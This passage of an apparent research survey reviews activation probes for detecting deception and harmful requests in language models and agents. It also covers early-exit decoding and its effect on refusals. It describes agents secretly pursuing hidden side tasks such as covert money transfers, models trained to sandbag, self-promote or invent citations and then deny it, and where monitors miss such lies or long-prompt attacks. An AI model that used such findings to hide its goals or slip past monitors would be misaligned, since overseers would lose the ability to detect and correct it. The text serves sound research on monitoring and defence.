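$$s(G) = \mathrm{MMD}^2(G, R_{\text{honest}}) - \mathrm{MMD}^2(G, R_{\text{deceptive}})$$

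$R_{\text{honest}}$ and $R_{\text{deceptive}}$ are collections of 750 training runs each. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how different two collections are, using a similarity function that the detector learns. The score is high when the new run is further from the honest runs than from the deceptive ones.

The AUROC was 0.894 with all steps before the decisive one, and 0.904 when the researchers left out the last seven of those steps. The second test included only runs with at least eight steps before the decisive one, and longer runs may simply be easier to classify, so the score may not mean that deception can be detected that far ahead. All eight detectors scored highest on the data with seven steps removed, including those trained on steps much closer to the decision, which supports this explanation.

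A second test used only the opening steps of each run. The detectors' average AUROC was 0.512 after one step, no better than guessing, and 0.800 after ten. The agent may not have run into the obstacle by the end of its first step, and so had nothing to hide. Li and colleagues also did not retrain the detectors for these shorter stretches. An average over one step may look different from the longer averages used in training, so the low initial score doesn't rule out an earlier signal.

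The detectors may also have picked up behaviour that was already visible in the text. An agent that will later invent a file might first guess more often or attend less to error messages, and the activations come from the tokens in which it does so. The paper does not compare its detectors with a classifier that reads the text of the same steps, so the results show that deception can be predicted before it happens, but not that predicting it requires activations. The researchers caution that their labels describe behaviour and are not direct evidence of intent.

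The paper also tests whether the signal affects what the agent does. Its detector flagged 216 of 250 runs that would become deceptive and 48 of 250 that would stay honest. In the flagged runs, the researchers steered every layer along the average difference between honest and deceptive runs. Of the 216 deceptive runs, 121 became honest, while 13 of the 48 honest ones became deceptive. The paper reports no comparison with a random direction, so some of the change could come from disturbing the model at all.

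### Reading while the model writes

Most research on deception probes uses tokens from the deceptive response itself. The standard example is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research. Their probe reads layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B (relative depth 0.28). In its training data, described in the previous section, the same true statement follows either an honest or a dishonest instruction.

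Natarajan and colleagues left out the end of each statement because the probe is meant to learn the model's disposition to say something false before it does so. For example, a sentence about the blue whale stops before the word "largest" or "smallest", so the model has not yet said anything false, even if the instruction disposes it to. In principle, the probe could then react before the false word appears, but it might also react just to an instruction that calls for dishonesty.

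Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on Apollo's insider-trading, sandbagging and role-play datasets. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 across the test sets. The role-play set has 371 scenarios that give a character a reason to lie, each with an honest and a deceptive reply. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* also uses this set.

The researchers averaged the probe's output over the tokens of a response, so the published scores describe complete responses. One could calculate a running average as the model writes, but these results don't show how soon it would become reliable.

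*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a later replication, found a problem with the false-positive results. The original paper described setting the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. The replication could reproduce the published performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the averages for whole responses. After this was corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive role-play responses, down from 96%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

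Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter how much deception the probe caught. They concluded that probes are promising for future monitoring but not yet a robust defence against deception. The failures to transfer between kinds of lie, described in the previous section, support that caution.

Probes of this kind have also given mixed results on models trained to underperform. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), deception probes generally gave higher scores to a model called Cedar when it was underperforming than when a password restored its full ability, but they did not work on another such model, Oak. Cooney and colleagues point out that the creators of these models doubted that the models represent themselves as sandbagging. If a model has merely learned to imitate a weaker one, it may have no deceptive plan for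 the probes to detect.

When an agent writes a long sequence of messages, averaging a probe's scores over all tokens can hide a single deceptive sentence among thousands of honest words. *AgentDecept* (2026) therefore takes the highest score of any token in a run. It trains separate probes for falsifying, concealing and equivocating at layer 27 of GLM-4.7-Flash, using real runs and invented dialogues. These probes also score text that the agent has already written, and the maximum over a whole run doesn't show when the high score occurred.

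### Asking a question afterwards

Researchers can probe for deception without relying on the deceptive text by adding a question after it, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and reading the activations on the model's answer. The question gives every response a similar ending, and it may make information more accessible, as the instruction to classify did in David and Fomin's work on malicious requests.

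The largest study of this kind is *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). FIBS is a dataset of 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a knowing falsehood. To avoid having to establish a model's private beliefs, the researchers mostly used conversations that themselves reveal the truth, such as one where an assistant receives a result from a tool and then misreports it. They trained four kinds of probe on six layers, spaced from 30% to 90% of the network's depth. The simplest averages six separate linear probes. The most complex is a small transformer that combines information from all six layers and every token of the question and answer.

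To monitor an agent, the researchers paused after each tool call and asked whether it had done anything the user did not request. They did not let the agent answer freely. They inserted "No" on one copy of the conversation and "Yes" on another, ran the model on both, and compared the probe's scores. For the average of six linear probes, the result is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{\ell}\Big[\sigma\big(s_\ell(\text{No})\big) - \sigma\big(s_\ell(\text{Yes})\big)\Big]$$

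where $s_\ell$ is the score at layer $\ell$, and $\sigma$ turns it into a probability that the answer is false. With invented numbers, suppose an agent has secretly moved money. The probes might give "No" an average probability of 0.9 and "Yes" 0.2, for a result of 0.7. For an honest agent, the figures might be 0.1 and 0.6, for a result of −0.5. The subtraction removes whatever the probe would have reported regardless of the answer.

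The main test used 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, in which an agent has an ordinary task and, in half of the runs, a hidden side task. On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions as text. On a second benchmark, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. At a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent steps in SHADE-Arena, the best probe caught 73% of the steps it should have flagged.

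These results do not test whether a probe can detect the plan before the agent acts on it. A separate model identified the first step in which the agent worked on its side task, and the researchers labeled that step and all later ones as positive. They labeled all earlier steps, and every step from honest runs, as negative. Correctly detecting the plan at an earlier step would therefore lower a probe's score.

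In one published run, for example, the agent was instructed to repay a user's friends and secretly send at least $5,000 to another account. It mentioned the secret task in its reasoning at the beginning but made the transfer only at step 32. All 31 earlier steps are labeled negative, even though the agent had stated its plan. This label is right for the researchers' question because the agent had not yet done anything unrequested.

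The reading comes after the agent has written a tool call but doesn't use the call's result. A system could therefore ask the question before executing the transfer, though after the agent has decided to make it.

The comparison with text monitors is also uneven. Those monitors were not given the agent's private instructions, which explicitly describe the side task. The probe is applied only to the final question and answer, but attention can carry information from the instructions to those tokens. The instructions alone can't explain the result, because they are the same before and after the first bad step. They could still help the probe distinguish a harmful action from a harmless one that looks similar.

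Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested falsehoods that the conversation does not reveal. They asked Chinese models about politically sensitive topics, using questions from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026). There is good evidence that such models contain more knowledge than their answers show. After general honesty training that included nothing about these topics, one model's answers included 73% of the relevant facts, up from 26%. The FIBS probes separated false answers from true ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest. However, the test excluded more than 80% of the answers, keeping only those that a judge considered clearly deceptive or clearly truthful.

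### The layers used at each time

The table below orders the studies by when the reading was taken. Only the studies in the top two rows compare layers in a way that shows where the information is easiest to read.

| Study | Time of reading | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | before output, last token of the prompt | middle layer | clearest near 0.45 |
| Dong and colleagues | before output, prompt only | compared separately | depends on the feature |
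| Li and colleagues | during the run, before the decisive step | all layers together | 0 to 1 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | during the response | 22 of 80 | 0.28 |
| *AgentDecept* | during the agent's messages | 27 | one layer |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | after each step, through a question | six layers together | 0.30–0.90 |
| Cooney and colleagues | after the response, through a question | one, chosen for each model | varies |

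None of these studies identifies the first layer where a deceptive plan becomes readable. The sleeper-agent result comes closest, but it describes a plan that the researchers installed. Combining layers has improved detection, but it makes it harder to tell at what depth a plan becomes readable. A probe that reads six layers at once could succeed because one of them is enough or because each adds information.

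### Two results on hidden goals

Detecting a hidden goal is a stricter test of probes than detecting a single lie, because the goal could affect many responses and the model's denial of it may look honest. Two studies of nearly the same models reached different conclusions about whether probes can detect such denials.

Cooney and colleagues, at AISI, fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to have one of seven hidden behaviours and deny it when asked. One version believed the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. Others made up citations, promoted themselves or deliberately failed at mathematics. The researchers suspected that many earlier models of this kind had only learned to produce a false answer, so they kept only denials where the model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden behaviour.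 They also checked whether some of the beliefs affected unfamiliar tasks.

They compared a probe built with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method with a new one that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?". The table shows median results for lies that models were prompted to tell and for denials by the trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

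| Probe | Balanced accuracy, requested lies | Balanced accuracy, hidden behaviour | AUROC, requested lies | AUROC, hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Both probes still ranked most false denials above honest answers, but their thresholds no longer worked well. A language model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected denials whose reasoning revealed the lie. The researchers concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

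To see whether fine-tuning caused the drop, they gave the gender secret to an ordinary model through its prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe then worked well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, while the older probe was still at chance. So fine-tuning seems to have made the secret harder for the "Did you lie?" probe to detect, and the older probe could not detect this kind of secret whether it was trained in or given in the prompt. Training a hidden behaviour into a model therefore does not always make it easy to read, even though it was easy to read in the sleeper agents.

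Hollinsworth and colleagues used the seven kinds of model, all built on one of the two base models, and added an eighth that secretly recommends a fictional cloud company. With a follow-up question and the written reasoning removed, their most complex probe had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. Its AUROC was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender-secret models and 0.63 on the model that fails at mathematics.

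Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared their results directly with those of Cooney and colleagues, although the two studies used different honest answers. Cooney and colleagues used answers to control questions, such as whether the model knew the user's age, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used denials of hidden goals that the model did not have. The mean AUROC for each group of models was as follows.

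| Probe | Four assorted behaviours | Gender secrets | Failing at mathematics | Median over models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooney and colleagues, "Did you lie?" | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, six layers | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, one layer | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.86 |

The bottom row gives the range for linear probes at four single layers, from 55% to 90% of the depth. At the worst of these layers, the median falls to about the level that Cooney and colleagues reported. Reading more layers and tokens with a more flexible probe explains roughly half of the gap when compared with the best single layer, and all of it when compared with the worst. The choice of honest answers and the training data could explain some of the rest. Cooney and colleagues trained on answers about which country a city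 is in, while FIBS covers many kinds of conversation.

The model's written reasoning may also have helped the FIBS probe in this comparison. The probe read the denial directly, without a follow-up question, while the reasoning was still in the conversation. That reasoning often states the hidden goal and the intention to deny it, so the 0.94 doesn't show that the probe could find the goal without such text. The test without the reasoning still gave a median of 0.91, but it also added a follow-up question and covered eight models instead of seven, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

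The two studies also disagree less than their headlines suggest. With the threshold set to flag no more than 2% of honest answers, the FIBS probe caught a median of 40% of the lies. A probe with an AUROC above 0.9 can help researchers decide which models to investigate, but it cannot establish that a particular model has no hidden goal, which is the standard Cooney and colleagues had in mind.

The follow-up question may also account for much of the probe's accuracy. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a much simpler method, in which they asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". The median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. In these models, the lie could therefore be detected from the output probabilities as well as from a probe on the middle layers. The simpler method might work less well on a model trained to lie consistently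 about its earlier answers.

Both studies had difficulty with the model that fails at mathematics. When the researchers had it answer a mathematics question before asking about its goal, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They suggest that the model doesn't necessarily represent itself as having the goal until the conversation includes an example. The higher score could also partly reflect the deliberately wrong answer now in the conversation, rather than the false denial.

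The model that recommends the cloud company shows more clearly how much the probe's results depend on the situation. It has this goal only when its instructions identify the user as a business customer. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers, but flagged only 2% of its similarly worded denials to users of the free service. This is reasonable, since the model behaves normally for free users, but an auditor who tested only the free service would find neither the behaviour nor an internal sign of it.

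A model may also have a harmful goal without representing anything it says as false. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) found that probes relying on internal conflict largely missed a model trained to endorse its harmful behaviour.

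## Early exit: stopping at an intermediate layer

If a probe can detect a harmful request halfway through the network, the model could in principle skip the remaining layers. Researchers already make models faster with early exit, which ends computation at an intermediate layer once a test indicates that the result is settled. That result is usually just the next word, so an exit test checks something much narrower than a safety probe does, even when both are linear classifiers on the same activations.

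### The exit rule

The usual procedure runs separately for each token the model generates:

1. Run the layers up to an exit point, layer $k$.
2. Compute a confidence score $c_k$ from the residual stream.
3. If $c_k \ge \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a threshold, apply the unembedding and output the most probable word.
4. Otherwise, continue to the next exit point. At the last layer, output a word whatever the score.

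Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, compared three confidence scores. The first is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely words. The second is the cosine similarity between the activations before and after a layer, which is high when the layer changes them little. The third comes from a linear classifier trained to predict whether the current layer's top word matches the final layer's.

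Suppose a 32-layer model uses the probability gap with a threshold of 0.9 (these numbers are invented). After layer 12, its two most likely words have probabilities of 0.48 and 0.41. The gap is 0.07, so the model continues. After layer 16, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.02. The gap is 0.93, so the model outputs the more likely word and skips the remaining 16 layers.

Schuster and colleagues estimated how much computation early exit could save by stopping an eight-layer summarization model, for each token, at the first layer whose top word matched the final layer's. The model needed an average of only 1.53 layers per token, and its score for overlap with reference summaries fell from 38.32 to 38.24. A real system can't use this test because it would have to run every layer to find the final layer's top word.

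Errors near the start of a text did more damage, since more words follow from them. The researchers therefore relaxed the threshold as the text grew:

$$\lambda'(t) = 0.9\,\lambda + 0.1\,e^{-\tau t/N}$$

Here $t$ is the token's position, $N$ is the maximum length, and $\tau$ controls how fast the threshold falls. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\tau = 4$, the threshold falls from 0.82 to about 0.72.

*LayerSkip* (2024) makes early exits more accurate by randomly dropping layers during training, later ones more often, and training all layers to predict tokens through the same unembedding. When the model generates text, its early layers draft several tokens and the remaining layers check and correct them. This made summarization up to 2.16 times as fast.

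### Keys and values from skipped layers

Stopping early at one token leaves out vectors that later tokens may need. At every layer, attention uses two vectors computed from each earlier token: a key, which is used to determine how much attention that token receives, and a value, which holds the information it passes on. The model stores these vectors so that it doesn't have to recompute them. If one token exits at layer 12 and the next goes on to layer 20, the first token's keys and values for layers 13 to 20 are missing.

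Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, compared four existing remedies and proposed another.

| Remedy | What the system does | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | runs the skipped layers later, if another token needs them | gives back much of the saving |
| Decreasing depth | never lets a token go deeper than the one before it | rules out many exits |
| State propagation | computes the missing keys and values from the exit layer's activations | only approximate |
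| Masking | hides the token from later tokens at the skipped layers | loses information |
| River-LLM | sends the token through compressed copies of the skipped layers | still runs every layer, in a cheaper form |

The compressed copies in River-LLM store each weight in 4 bits and run 2.4 times as fast as the originals. Their keys and values stay close to the real ones, with an average cosine similarity above 0.97. The whole system speeds up text generation by a factor of 1.53 to 2.16.

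Small changes in how a model fills in the keys and values of skipped layers can greatly affect its performance. Schuster and colleagues used state propagation, in which each skipped layer applies its own key and value matrices to the exit layer's activations. When they instead copied the exit layer's keys and values to the skipped layers, a method that *FlexEE* (2026) lists among the common remedies, the summarization score dropped from 38.24 to 23.02. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) trained a version of Llama-3-8B to skip individual layers while still computing their keys and values. Without those keys and values, its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 66.64% to 0.83%.

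Stopping a request for safety reasons avoids this problem, because the model generates no later tokens that would need the missing vectors. If the probe flags nothing, the model runs the remaining layers as usual.

### How many layers a word needs

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used the tuned lens to follow predictions through the layers of four models. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time at the first layer and about a third of the time at the last. Later layers changed almost 80% of these early predictions. Function words and punctuation settled earliest, while nouns and verbs took longer. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) found a similar order in models that repeat the same layers, with spaces needing the fewest repetitions.

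Gupta and colleagues found that when a factual answer had several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token needed the most layers. On multiple-choice questions, the models moved the available options to the top of the token ranking in the first half of the network and chose between them in the second half. Models might choose between opening with "Sorry" and "Sure" in the same way, but the study didn't examine refusals.

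Recent models appear to leave much less room for early exit. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) let each model stop as soon as a layer's word scores were similar enough to the final layer's, again using knowledge a real system wouldn't have. They looked for the largest share of layers a model could skip while losing at most about five percentage points of accuracy.

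| Model | Layers skipped, general knowledge | Layers skipped, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Shen and Zou, by contrast, estimated that the small model Llama-3.2 1B could in theory run 3.3 times as fast with a 6% loss of accuracy. Most of the difference probably comes from the readout. Wei and colleagues applied the model's own unembedding directly to the middle layers and required all the word scores to be similar, whereas Shen and Zou used trained exit layers and required only the same top word. The layer at which a word counts as settled therefore depends on both the readout and the model.

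Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, found that the share of tokens that can exit early also depends heavily on the text. Kaplan attached a trained readout halfway up a 28-layer Qwen model and set the threshold so that 90% of the words produced by exiting early were ones the full model might plausibly have chosen. On arithmetic word problems, 96% of tokens could exit early, but on explanations in Chinese only 8% could.

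The arithmetic result looks much worse when judged by the answers. Three models that each solved 60 problems at full depth solved only 10 to 28 with early exit. Most of the words were acceptable, but a single wrong digit can make a solution incorrect.

The confidence test requires applying the unembedding, which in Kaplan's 28-layer model takes about as much computation as five layers. A token normally takes 28 + 5 = 33 layers' worth of computation. One that exits at layer 14 takes 14 + 5 = 19, but one that fails the test there needs the unembedding twice and takes 38. Early exit therefore saves computation only if more than 26% of tokens pass, so at 8% it would slow the model down. A linear safety probe takes far less computation than the confidence test because it computes one weighted sum instead of a score for every word in the vocabulary.

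### Exit tests and safety probes

Schuster and colleagues' linear exit classifier has the same form as the probes in earlier sections, but it predicts something different, and its prediction is used differently.

| | Exit test | Safety probe |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | whether later layers would change the next word | a property of the request or the whole answer |
| Training labels | the model's own final-layer words | judgements about harm, refusal or honesty |
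| Typical use | at every generated token | once, at the end of the prompt |
| After a stop | the model outputs a word and continues | the user gets no answer, or a standard refusal |
| Wrong stop | one word may change, and later words with it | an innocent user gets no help |
| Missed stop | some wasted computation | a possible harmful answer |

Any text can provide unambiguous labels for an exit test, because the final layer's output counts as the right answer. A safety probe needs examples that people have labeled, and it can learn their wording or topic instead of the property being labeled. A missed exit only wastes computation, so an engineer can set a strict threshold and accept fewer exits. But a stricter threshold on a safety probe lets more harmful requests through, while wrongly flagging fewer innocent users.

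*LayerSkip* can also correct an exit error, because the remaining layers check each drafted word. Checking a safety stop the same way would require running those layers, so stopping early would save no computation.

If stopping at an intermediate layer leaves the next word unchanged, the later layers weren't needed for that word. But whether the model will refuse may still be undetermined at that layer, since "I" can begin both "I cannot help with that" and "I can help with that". Conversely, a probe might predict a refusal at a layer where the first word is still uncertain, for example between "Sorry" and "I".

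Guarantees about early exit can also hold when refusals fail. Schuster and colleagues calibrate their threshold so that, with high probability, the average difference between the early and full outputs stays below a chosen limit. If the difference runs from 0 to 1 and one request in 1,000 is harmful, the model could get every refusal wrong and raise the average by at most 0.001.

### What skipping layers does to refusals

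Li and Harris tested this directly by comparing Llama-3-8B with two versions that skip layers. FlexiDepth can skip any of layers 17 to 32, and DiffSkip can skip MLP updates. A token that skips one layer can still pass through later ones, so this is not strict early exit. The table also includes their own version, SafeDepth, which learns which layers to keep based on the safety of complete answers.

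| Measure | Full model | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 8.33% | 41.67% | 31.25% | 30.21% |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | 9.00% | 55.44% | 45.56% | 25.25% |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 3.77% | 11.95% | 11.95% | 5.72% |
| Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | 0.32% | 1.60% | 2.24% | 0.92% |
| Refusals of harmless requests, XSTest | 4.40% | 12.00% | 12.00% | 4.00% |

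Skipping layers weakened refusal most on jailbreaks, while the models still refused nearly all StrongREJECT requests. FlexiDepth and DiffSkip also refused more harmless requests on XSTest, so they had become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more willing to answer. DiffSkip's figures are harder to interpret because 92% of its answers on WildJailbreak degenerated into repeated text.

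FlexiDepth also adds trained components, which could have weakened refusals on their own. To test this, Li and Harris made it run every layer it would have skipped. Harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell to 7.6%, about the level of the original model, so skipping caused most of the damage. Restoring the layers only while the model read the prompt reduced the rate to 9.6%, whereas restoring them only during the answer left it at 36.4%. The model's refusals therefore depended mainly on how fully it processed the request. However, restoring the layers only for the prompt also increased unwanted refusals on XSTest from 12.0% to 27.6%.

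The researchers then restored one layer at a time during the prompt. Restoring only layer 18 or only layer 20 cut harmful answers from 50.0% to 21.9%, while restoring layer 23 cut them only to 46.9% and restoring layer 32 had no effect. The percentages are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests the test used a few dozen prompts, so small differences between layers mean little. Layers 18 and 20, which had the large effects, are at relative depths of 0.56 and 0.63. This is just above the middle of the network, where other experiments also found that a judgement of harm turns into a refusal.

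A probe could already read harmfulness at layer 16 with an AUROC of 0.946, but a clear reading there didn't guarantee that the model would refuse. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 were on the harmful side of the probe's threshold at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer. Most refusals didn't depend on any one later layer. Skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases, and running a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal in one. Another 170 refusals remained refusals after such a change.

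There is less evidence on strict early exit. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) took only the first word of the answer from an earlier layer of Llama 2 13B Chat. At the most effective layer, the model responded to 40% of disguised harmful requests, compared with 39% normally. *Layer-wise Alignment* (2024) reports that in models that also process images, stopping early in the image-processing part can turn a safe answer into a harmful one.

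An exit error would probably do the most harm in the first few words of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mostly changes a model's first few output tokens, and that opening with a refusal strongly affects whether the rest of the response is safe. Refusal words sometimes appear only in late layers, as they did in Qwen2.5-7B, so a model that exits before those layers may need a trained readout to open with a refusal.

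### Safety classifiers that stop early

A safety classifier doesn't need the late layers to produce fluent text, so it can stop early with less risk. Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024), in *EEG-Defender*, built one for jailbreaks. For each layer, they averaged the activations of harmful prompts that the model had refused and of benign prompts. A new prompt gets a vote $v_i = 1$ at layer $i$ if it lies closer to the harmful average, and $v_i = 0$ otherwise. The system refuses if

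$$\sum_{i=1}^{\lfloor \alpha L \rfloor} v_i > t$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $\alpha$ the share of layers that vote, and $t$ a threshold. The researchers used early and middle layers because jailbreak prompts resembled harmful prompts there and moved towards benign ones higher up. In Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco, this reduced the success rate of jailbreaks by about 85%.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) separates harmful from benign prompts even earlier, within the first 12% of the layers, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99 in eight models. On a stricter test, in which the benign prompts also contained alarming words, its detector still reached 0.86 to 0.95 in seven of the models within the first 19% of the layers.

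*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) applies the idea to a separate monitoring model, which reads a record of an agent's actions and classifies it as safe or unsafe. In the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, a linear probe worked best at layer 22, where its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes) was 80.9, compared with 79.0 at the last layer. A more complex readout scored 85.3 using only the first 22 layers and 86.2 using all of them. Skipping the last 14 layers therefore saves about 39% of the monitor's computation and lowers this readout's score by less than one point. It doesn't reduce the agent's own computation.

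Stopping early also rules out combining evidence from the whole network, which can reduce detection performance. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe on the attention output of every layer at the last token of the prompt and averaged the probes' scores before applying the sigmoid. It compared this average with the best single layer, chosen on training data, for six models and three sets of true and false statements. The average scored higher for all 18 pairs of model and statement set, by 0.55 to 5.15 AUROC points (hundredths of the AUROC scale used elsewhere). Mean AUROC was 89.69 points for the average and 87.49 for the best single layer.

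In a test on nine conditions, averaging over all layers also beat averaging over only the lower or only the upper half. Learning a separate weight for each layer helped very little beyond that, and with little training data it did worse than a plain average. A system that stops at layer 12 can average its first 12 probes, but these results suggest it would lose some accuracy.

HalluTracer studies hallucination, not deception. In the 18 conditions, the probes predict whether a statement in the prompt is true, so the model isn't making a claim. On a fourth benchmark, TruthfulQA, the task is to predict whether the model's upcoming answer will contain an error, and the AUROC was lower, between 71 and 81 points. An answer counts as an error if it is factually wrong, whether or not the model represents it as false. The result gives researchers a reason to try averaging when probing for deception,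 but doesn't show that it would help as much.

### How much computation a stop saves

Counting token-layers (one token passing through one layer) gives a simple estimate of the compute a safety stop saves. Suppose a 32-layer model receives a 1,000-token prompt and would write a 500-token answer. The complete run takes 1,500 × 32 = 48,000 token-layers. If a probe stops the request after layer 12, the run takes 1,000 × 12 = 12,000.

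| Where the run stops | Token-layers | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| **After layer 12, at the end of the prompt** | **12,000** | **75%** |
| After all 32 layers, at the end of the prompt | 32,000 | 33% |
| After 50 tokens of the answer | 33,600 | 30% |
| No stop | 48,000 | 0% |

The third row represents a monitor that reads the answer as the model writes it. When one such monitor, *PGuard* (2026), detected an unsafe response, it did so within the first tenth of the text 86.3% of the time.

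Few requests are harmful, however. If the probe stops one request in 1,000 at layer 12, the average saving in computation is 75% ÷ 1,000, or 0.075%. Saving computation is therefore a poor reason to stop harmful requests early.

Token-layers are also an imperfect measure of computation and time. They leave out the probe, the unembedding and the extra work attention takes as the text gets longer. They also count prompt and answer tokens equally, although a model processes the prompt in parallel and the answer one token at a time. Kaplan notes that when a model serves a single user, most of the time per generated token goes into loading the model's weights. All the prompt's tokens can share one load, so most of the time saved would come from not writing the answer, and a probe at the last layer would save that time too. In a data centre, the upper layers may have to run anyway for other users'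 requests in the same batch.

The example also assumes that the model would otherwise have written a 500-token answer, but a refusal would have been much shorter. In Li and Harris's tests on WildJailbreak, the full model's responses averaged 123 tokens and FlexiDepth's averaged 358, partly because FlexiDepth refused less often. Although FlexiDepth skipped layers, it needed 7.1 trillion operations per request, compared with 4.0 trillion for the full model.

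Finally, the count treats every stop as correct. If the probe also flagged 1% of harmless requests, it would stop about ten of them for every harmful one. The average saving would rise to about 0.8%, mostly from withholding answers that users should have received.

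## Acting on the readout before the answer

A model has to run all its layers at the last token of the prompt before it can produce the first word of its answer, so a probe at any layer can be read in time to block the answer. If a 32-layer model takes half a second to process a prompt, a reading from layer 12 is ready after about 0.19 seconds and one from layer 32 after 0.5 seconds, both before the user has seen anything. A developer who only wants to block harmful requests can therefore use whichever layer gives the fewest errors, or combine readings from all of them.

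Depth matters for steering within the same pass, because a reading at layer 20 comes too late to change layer 10. To change layer 10, the software would have to run the prompt again or wait for the next token. Depth also determines how much computation an early stop saves, though the average saving is tiny when few requests are harmful.

There is often still time to act on a readout after the prompt ends. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and an agent's tool call has no effect until software executes it. Software can also hold back a draft until a probe has checked it, though this makes the user wait.

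Intervening helps only when the model is about to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. The developer can then block the request, send it to a stronger check, add a reminder to the prompt, or steer the model.

### Blocking the request

Zhao and colleagues used their harmfulness readings to build Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activations fall in the harmful or the harmless cluster. If the request looks unsafe, Latent Guard can cut off the model's response. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model fine-tuned to recognize unsafe text. On prompts that had used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard was right 17.8% of the time.

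The jailbreak tests included only prompts that had succeeded, which are the ones a guard most needs to catch. All of them were harmful, so the 75% is the share caught and doesn't measure false alarms. Latent Guard was also better than Llama Guard at recognizing harmless requests that a model had refused by mistake, but marking such a request as safe doesn't make the model answer it.

*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* reports similar results for a small detector that combines readings taken at several depths before generation begins. The detector missed half as many harmful prompts as the models failed to refuse, and its accuracy stayed above 94% under adversarial attacks.

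Google has put probes into its public Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. The paper's probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash at every token of the prompt and combine the readings into a single score.

How the token scores are combined matters a lot in long prompts. Suppose 100 tokens of a harmful request each score 5, and they sit in a 900,000-token prompt where every other token scores −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score avoids this problem, but then a single misleading token can cause a false alarm, and a long prompt is more likely to contain one. One probe of this type flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. As a compromise, the researchers chose to compute a weighted average over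 each run of ten tokens and take the highest of these averages.

The table compares this probe with a simple linear probe that averages over all tokens and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same requests. All figures are error rates.

| Test | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
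| Security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Conversations that escalate | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
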